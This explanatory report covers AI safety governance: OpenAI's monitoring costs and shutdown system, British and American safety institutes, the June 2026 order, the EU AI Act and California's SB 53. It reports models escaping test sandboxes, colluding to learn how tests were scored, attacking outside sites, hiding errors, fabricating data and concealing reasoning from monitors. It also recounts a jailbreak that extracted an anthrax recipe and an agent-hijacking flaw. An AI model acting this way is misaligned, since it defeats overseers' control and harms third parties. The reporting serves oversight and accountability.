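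OpenAI puts the cost at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored." Inference means running a model rather than training it, so the 20 percent is an added cost on the monitored work, not a share of OpenAI's total compute. The figure is an average, and OpenAI says the cost varies a lot between jobs. A spokesperson said in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company doesn't plan to pass the cost directly to customers.

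Suppose a training job takes 100 units of compute without monitoring and 120 with it. The monitors then use 20 of the 120 units, or about 17 percent of the total. If the monitors have to share the same chips, a job that took ten weeks now takes twelve.

Most training jobs also use compute to adjust the model. If running the model takes 70 of the 100 units, monitoring adds only 14, for a total of 114.

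For the company as a whole, the cost depends on how much of its work it monitors. In the next example, a company used 1,000 units a month before it introduced monitoring:

| Share of compute that is monitored inference | Extra compute for monitoring | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 60 | 5.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 200 | 16.7% |

OpenAI hasn't published the percentage in the first column. Without it, nobody outside the company can work out what the monitoring costs in total.

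This is one reason not to compare the figure with OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute for alignment research. The two percentages also cover different work. Monitoring is an ongoing task that can catch a model misbehaving today. Research is supposed to produce methods that make later models safer, including models that can fool today's monitors.

Monitoring costs also rise and fall with the amount of work monitored. If the company in the example doubles its monitored training from 300 units to 600, its monitoring bill doubles from 60 to 120. It could then report twice as much spending on safety just by training more. If it stopped training, the bill would fall to zero, though the company would arguably be acting more safely. A fixed share for research reduces this problem, because the company can keep funding research during a pause.

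OpenAI's monitoring is an expense similar to the safety classifiers that Anthropic left out of its 6 percent figure. A company that reports its compute should probably list such expenses separately.

The monitoring may also become less effective over time. Much of it depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Forlini points out that research by Anthropic and others has found that this text doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this text. He has also called the ability to monitor this reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction." If that trend continues, the same 20 percent will provide less protection.

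### More incidents and a second pause

In early September, days after Astra's release began, Fortune (2026) reported evidence of another incident involving a different group of OpenAI's agents. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases under a new system for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). In some of these cases, models had hidden their errors.

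By the end of September the total had passed a dozen cases, 杨 reports. Models had tried to break into organizations without being told to, and some of the targets were US government websites. Models had also made up data and put files on the public internet without permission. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed break-outs from testing as well, but OpenAI had the most cases of worrying behaviour. That may be partly because it looked harder after July or published more of what it found. But experts also considered some of its cases the most troubling, which more disclosure doesn't explain.

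OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A month earlier, the company had announced stronger isolation from the internet and started to put it in place. The second failure suggests that those controls were incomplete or weaker than OpenAI had thought. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

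During this pause, on 28 September, the company proposed a stricter rule for itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and how they investigate misaligned behaviour.

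This proposal is useful because it applies before a company decides whether to release a model. Most safety frameworks concentrate on that decision, but the July model did its damage during tests, and OpenAI never planned to release it. A safety case for training would have required OpenAI to explain how it would notice if a model got out.

### The rules by November

OpenAI carried out much of this in the autumn. On 23 October it announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the offline environment where models now train, to look for weaknesses. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate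 between tasks that should have been separate. It is uncomfortable that the models found so much, but it is far better for OpenAI to discover these weaknesses through its own tests than to hear of them from another company's security team.

In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. OpenAI had reason to want such a system because an earlier alert had not led to the expected stop, as Olivier (2026) mentions in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*. Control Room ends a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it.

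Control Room controls each job's permission to run. When staff or a monitor decides to stop a job, Control Room marks it as ended. The next time the job tries to run the model, the software checks its status and blocks it. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take a moment to expire, a delay OpenAI wants to eliminate. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, all the jobs that depend on it lose permission until it is working again. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that it covered all frontier research jobs by 10 November and that OpenAI was extending it to others.

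The 35 seconds start only when someone has decided to stop the job. Under the August procedure, an alert could take 30 minutes and the staff's assessment another 30, so a dangerous job could run for about an hour before that decision. OpenAI has since shortened this delay for some cases. The work now stops automatically if OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

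OpenAI brought the rules together on 18 November. They divide a model's life into three stages, and OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one to the next:

| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Tests of alignment and close monitoring |
| Release to customers | Safeguards against misuse and misaligned behaviour at large scale |

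The review before staff use addresses an old gap, since many OpenAI teams had been using its latest model before outside testers finished testing it. But OpenAI still makes the final decision at each stage, and its executives could disregard the findings of an internal review as they disregarded the two employees' warnings.

### What outsiders have confirmed

The attack itself is not in dispute. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its understanding of events. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn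 how the test was scored, which largely fits OpenAI's explanation.

Outsiders know much less about the remedies. The 20 percent, the extent of both pauses and the 35 seconds all come from OpenAI itself. An evaluator with access to the job records could check all three fairly easily, and on 12 September Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

A few weeks later, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired questioned whether the company would keep that promise. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its work on safety cases. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the July investigation. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said that they had stayed within the company's norms for working with outsiders. They feared that OpenAI would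 use their dismissal to justify limiting METR's access, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

They have an interest in defending their conduct, and their letter gives only one side of a personnel dispute. But they were not hostile to everything OpenAI had done. They praised its cooperation with outside investigators that summer as one of its proudest achievements.

### Safety after harm, or proof that OpenAI can stop

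Critics say OpenAI acted only after the damage was done. Marcus (2026) writes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that a greedy company made a bad choice, and wants its management replaced. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo blames poor security and careless training that left the models inclined to behave this way, though he doesn't think other AI companies are much better (杨).

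The order of events mostly supports the critics. OpenAI had working monitors before July but extended them to these tests only afterwards. It cut training off from the internet only after a second model had got through. In each case, the company knew about the danger in general terms but paid for protection only after the danger had embarrassed it.

OpenAI's defenders can point out that in its pauses the company held back its largest training run, delayed Astra and gave up a release, in a market where a few weeks matter. Many people had doubted that a leading developer would ever voluntarily stop profitable work. Altman told *TIME* that getting AI safety right was more important than any company's momentum, and Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," according to Forkast.

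The Astra delay is the best evidence on that side, because Astra hadn't harmed anyone. OpenAI had written down a threshold and what it would do if a model reached it, and it slowed down when test results came close. No such rule covered the employees' warning, so executives could weigh it against a launch date and choose the launch. This suggests that a written condition can change a company's behaviour where a general commitment to safety doesn't. But this is only one case, and it came less than three weeks after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the attack. Nobody can tell whether the company would have followed the rule as readily if the attack hadn't happened.

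The new alerts also would not have replaced the two employees' warnings, because alerts can come only from monitored work and the employees' complaint was that OpenAI wasn't monitoring enough. The company has since closed that gap by making monitoring compulsory for its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The next gap will probably be elsewhere, and OpenAI will depend on its staff to notice it and on its executives to listen. It could require executives to answer such warnings in writing and send a copy to the board's safety committee, which would use almost no compute.

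## British and American government institutes for AI safety

OpenAI decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough. Britain and the United States each have a public body that could give a second opinion, though neither body can stop a company from releasing a model. Both were set up around the time of the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where world leaders met to discuss AI safety. The British institute has about 100 employees and roughly eight times the yearly budget of its American counterpart, which in November 2026 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

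### Two budgets

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute at the summit. It grew out of a task force his government had started earlier that year with £100 million. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and he recalls them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has received £360 million from the government, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American institute's $10 million budget at about an eighth of the British one's. The British institute therefore gets about $80 million (£60 million) a year, so the £360 million must cover several years.

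The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made it industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, named after "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI.

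| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | Up to $10 million |
| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | "Tiny," with recent departures |
| Leader | An interim director in May 2026 | An acting director, who also runs the centre's parent institute |
| Publishing | Publishes some research and keeps much of it private | Had stopped by August 2026 |
| Power over companies | None | None |

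The government hired a director for the American centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders will have trouble noticing softer findings as long as the centre doesn't publish its reports.

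### From an appropriation to a test

In the United States, Congress authorises how much a public body may receive and must separately appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

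Even $20 million would require a later appropriation. Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 budget after the November elections, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Congress could roughly estimate the centre's budget from its workload. Suppose six developers each finish four frontier models a year, and the centre tests every model for three kinds of danger. If each test takes five people six weeks, including preparation and writing up, the total is 2,160 person-weeks, or about 47 full-time testers. At $270,000 each for salary and overheads, they would cost nearly $13 million, excluding compute. With these invented numbers, $10 million is too little and $20 million might be enough. Because the exact amount is uncertain, as Obernolte said, Congress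 has reason to start with an estimate and correct it.

Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may soon be worth $900 billion. A public institute can recruit some people on these terms by relying on their sense of duty, but it will probably struggle to keep them for long. The American bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

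Testers also need compute to run automated attacks and study models. The AI Security Institute promises its staff "substantial funding and computing resources" and priority access to top models. A figure in chip-hours would be more useful than this description, because an institute short of compute may have to settle for quick tests.

To test a model, an institute needs access to it, which only the developer can provide. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the American institute. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models before release. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, in April, Britain's institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get it for safety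 testing.

Access to a company's models depends on the goodwill of both the company and the US government. When the European Commission asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic replied that it needed permission from the US government, according to people familiar with the talks. The British institute also gets no information about how companies train their top models. Its testers can try to make a finished model misbehave, but they can't check whether its training taught it to hide bad behaviour.

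### Findings and fixes

In May 2026 a *New York Times* reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The institute took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

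Xander Davies, who leads this team, said the institute shares such results with the companies, which "try to fix it, report something back to us." His statement is good evidence that companies respond, though he has an interest in saying so and didn't describe a specific fix.

In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that staff at the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the centre's report.

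OpenAI had strong reasons to fix those flaws, because the repair was quick and the attack would have hurt its customers. A finding that called for months of delay would be a harder test of a company's willingness to listen. The Mythos findings were not such a test, because Anthropic had already decided not to release the model publicly when the British institute published them, six days after the announcement. Security experts cited the findings widely, so they were useful outside Anthropic.

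Some of the institute's work is less directly tied to releases. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. It also studies whether models detect tests and behave differently in them, which would make good results on other tests less reassuring.

### Grants for outside research

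Britain's AI Security Institute also funds safety research by outside researchers. It puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, about $20 million at the exchange rate above.

The institute makes some of its grants through the Alignment Project, which offers funding, compute and collaboration to researchers working on how to keep highly capable AI under control. Governments, companies, philanthropists and investors contribute to the project. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said in an article by Greenberg for the news site Digit that alignment is progressing too slowly compared with AI development. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the same problem. Public grants can keep such research going when a company loses interest, and the results are available to every developer.

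Another programme, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. Its grants go up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*), so it can support at least 25 projects. A grant of that size would pay for one or two researchers for a year, but not for large experiments on frontier models.

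In the United States, the House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This programme, a pilot since 2024, gives researchers and students access to compute and data. A permanent programme would help academics who study safety, but it isn't reserved for them. Another bill would have the National Science Foundation support training in how to build trustworthy AI systems.

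### The budgets next to OpenAI's

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. The table shows this spending next to the two government budgets.

| | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centre | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Congress's appropriation for the centre |
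| British institute | About $80 million | One year, as of November 2026 | The institute's whole budget |
| OpenAI | About $7 billion | 2024 | Compute only, without salaries |

OpenAI spent about 700 times the American centre's budget on compute, and nearly 90 times the British institute's. The gap is probably much larger now, because the OpenAI figure is two years older and developers' compute spending has grown fast. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months up to mid-2026. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in alone used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. The upper estimate is one and a half times the American centre's annual budget.

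The gap is so large that neither institute could repeat a developer's research to check it. They have to choose a few dangers to study and rely on the company for the model and for information about it. The gap also makes low funding hard to excuse on grounds of cost.

A government doesn't have to match a developer's spending, because the developer pays to train the model, and testing a finished model costs far less. It would be fairer to compare the institutes' budgets with what companies spend on testing, but companies don't publish that in a comparable form. The American centre's $10 million also leaves out AI work at other American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which the president gave a leading role in June 2026. The British institute has eight times the money but no more power to delay a model than the American centre has.

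### The June 2026 order

The AI model Mythos alarmed the American government in April, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting about it. Trump was due on 21 May to sign an order on testing such models, but he cancelled the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. He signed a revised version on 2 June without an event (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, September 2026) interprets this order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a more cautious turn by an administration that had at first left companies fairly free to act as they chose.

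The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyber-defence.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models," after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
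4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early.

The officials in charge had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the test and the voluntary framework. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

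The text counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although O'Brien and others describe them as coming before public release, which may be much later. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could get it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered only two days would still comply.

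Thirty days is long enough for some useful testing. The British institute got past ChatGPT's safeguards in six hours. It would probably take longer to study whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or to run a trial of how much the model helps novices with biology.

The order has larger gaps than the length of the window. The NSA's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so the order might not cover a model that could help people make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Access also depends on a planned release, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the July attack. If the tests find something dangerous, the developer still decides what to do. The order specifically does not authorise requiring a licence or government approval before release.

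The order also makes little use of the centre that Congress funds to test AI. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of the centre's parent institute. In an analysis that PPC Land cites, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the Treasury may have a leading role because it is one of the few departments whose cybersecurity capacity survived recent staff cuts. The agencies must carry out the order with money they already have or that Congress later provides.

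Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, argues that careful companies will take part and get the government's endorsement, while careless ones can decline without penalty. Ferren expects the leading American companies to join anyway, if only to avoid stricter rules. Both are probably right, since McDonogh's objection mainly concerns developers outside that group, including those in China. Vinh Nguyen, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, worries that officials could define a covered model too narrowly, letting dangerous systems escape testing, or so broadly that the work exhausts the few people able to do it.

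Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had the opposite concern. He welcomed the order as voluntary but thought the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government punish companies it is in conflict with. This is plausible, since Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Published criteria would help, but a detailed classified test has to stay secret so that developers don't train their models to pass it.

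Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily taken apart. Biden's order had required developers of powerful systems to test them and share the results with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in the two orders are similar. The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

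### The October task force

After the summer's incidents, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Trump described his main aim as keeping America in the lead, along with protecting Americans' interests (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

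The White House's AI task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The third area is the closest the American government has come to assigning somebody the problem of losing control of AI. The report's usefulness will depend partly on whether the advisers get access to unreleased models and to companies' records of incidents.

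Michael's job is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to correct problems. But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report a problem.

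At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Such reports would fill a gap in disclosure. Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) notes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

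The US government may lose an older reporting tool in the meantime. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects businesses that share information about threats with each other and the government, was due to expire in December 2026. Without it, a bank's lawyers might advise against sharing the details of an attack, even if the new standards were good.

### Planning for a loss of control

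Neither government appears to have published an emergency plan for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, listed three capacities that a government needs for AI: awareness of what is happening, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response. The British institute prepares for new threats with the national security agencies and keeps much of that work private, so unpublished plans may exist. The American order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, which would give an escaped model fewer ways into other systems.

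Governments have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a capable model might read a published plan. But companies and hospitals at least need to know whom to call, as the July attack shows. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. For several days, Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI didn't realise that the attackers were on its own computers. If both had reported to one office staffed around the clock, it might have made the connection sooner.

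A plan would also have to settle who can order a shutdown. OpenAI can now quickly stop its own research jobs, but that wouldn't stop a copy of a model that had escaped to somebody else's computers. Officials would need a way to identify the data centre, the legal power to make its owner cut off the copy, and a contact in the other country if the data centre is abroad. They could work this out before anyone knows how likely such an escape is, and practising it once a year would cost very little, even for a centre with the American one's budget.

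## European and Californian law

Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to punish a model's developer and keep the model off the market. The British and American institutes can test a model but can do neither. A California law in force since January 2026 allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. When California took OpenAI to court in November, it relied mainly on an older law against unfair business practices. Neither the EU nor California requires companies to spend a set amount on safety.

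### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, its developer has to:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
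- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Act contains little detail on how to carry them out. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

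The Code's safety and security chapter requires a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments do. A company must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The main difference from Seoul is that the company must send its framework to the AI Office. Before it puts a model on the market, it must also send the office a report, fairly similar to a safety case, that justifies doing so.

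### The measure on resources

Measure 8.2 of the chapter is called "Allocation of appropriate resources." A company's management bodies, such as its board, must oversee the resources that go to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources have to be appropriate to the risks from the company's models, and they include four things:

1. staff
2. money
3. access to information and knowledge
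4. compute

Measure 8.2 is more specific than the Seoul commitments, which mention only "sufficient resources", because it lists compute separately and makes senior people responsible for overseeing it. At OpenAI, the managers who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips answered to nobody outside the company. Under Measure 8.2, a regulator could ask the board why a safety team was short of compute. The measure might not have helped Superalignment, though, because it covers people who manage the risks of the company's own models, and Superalignment was doing research for models that didn't exist yet.

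The Code doesn't explain why the measure has no minimum amount, but three reasons are likely. The Code is for companies of very different sizes, and a minimum that is trivial for Google could bankrupt a start-up. Setting the minimum as a share of the budget would require an agreed definition of safety work, and none exists. The Act contains no spending requirement, and a code meant to help companies comply with it could not easily add one.

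"Appropriate" is no more precise than "sufficient," but the AI Office can now demand an explanation. If a company promises a series of tests, the office can ask how many people will run them and whether that is enough.

### Who signed the Code

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

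A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. This may be why the resource clause in Meta's 2026 framework resembles Measure 8.2.

### Enforcement since August 2026

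The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. It can request documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), order a company to fix problems (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

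The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says supervision before August was very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that companies should have their documents ready by now. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these rules.

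The July attack on Hugging Face came less than three weeks before the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a corporate blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware that their model was involved. OpenAI announced the attack about a day after connecting it to its models, so it could have met that deadline and still told the public first. Faster reporting might not have made much difference, because the longer delay was in noticing the attack, which a reporting deadline does little to shorten.

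The power to demand access will also be hard to use against a company that needs the US government's permission to give it, as Anthropic said it did for Mythos. The Commission can now threaten a fine, but Anthropic could face conflicting demands from the Commission and the US government, and a fine wouldn't give the testers access to the model.

### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about a third as many as the British institute, which has no legal powers. The unit is part of the Commission and doesn't appear to publish separate accounts, so its budget is harder to establish. In 2025 the Commission sought outside technical help with AI safety through a tender worth about €9 million.

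If six developers each release four frontier models a year, and testing a model for one of the Code's four dangers takes five people six weeks, testing every model for all four would require about 63 full-time testers. The unit has little more than half that many people, and some of them have to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports.

The Act makes developers do the testing, however, so the Commission can save its own evaluations for cases where a company's documents are inadequate or a serious risk needs investigating. Tax authorities similarly audit a few people and rely on the rest to fear an audit, which works only if the auditors can recognise a bad return. The AI Office therefore needs people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company has left out, and those people can earn far more at the companies.

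The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules for frontier models, and those rules started on time, so delays elsewhere in the Act matter less for these models. By March 2026, months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be their contact point for market surveillance. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has also postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later.

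### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

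A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 has no equivalent of Measure 8.2. It does call for a public computing cluster, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. However, the state would have to fund the cluster separately, and the cluster would not increase the resources of a company's own safety team.

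Companies can still decide what their frameworks require. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Anthropic used this freedom shortly before SB 53 took effect by writing a separate, thinner framework to comply with the law, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that sets out the Midas Project's evidence. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so when Anthropic dropped that policy's pause commitment in February 2026, it did not change the document it had submitted to comply with the law.

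Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, which is a reason to let companies write the rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also recommends starting with mandatory transparency. If a law had fixed the details of Anthropic's first framework, the company would have had to keep testing every three months, a schedule it later found too rushed. But SB 53 penalises companies for breaking specific promises and not for making vague ones, so their lawyers will prefer vague promises.

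### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't require them to tell the public.

The Hugging Face attack probably fell outside this duty. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The statute also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not in evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. KQED reads this exclusion as applying to OpenAI's test. A lawyer could dispute that, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and not escape,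 but it is at best unclear whether the law covers one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered more. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the changes made before it passed:

- Some kinds of incident now count only if they result in actual harm.
- Risk assessments of internally used models go to the state and not to the public.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
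- False statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says the bill was weakened because of lobbying by the technology industry. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. He had reason to compromise, because the governor had vetoed his more demanding bill the year before.

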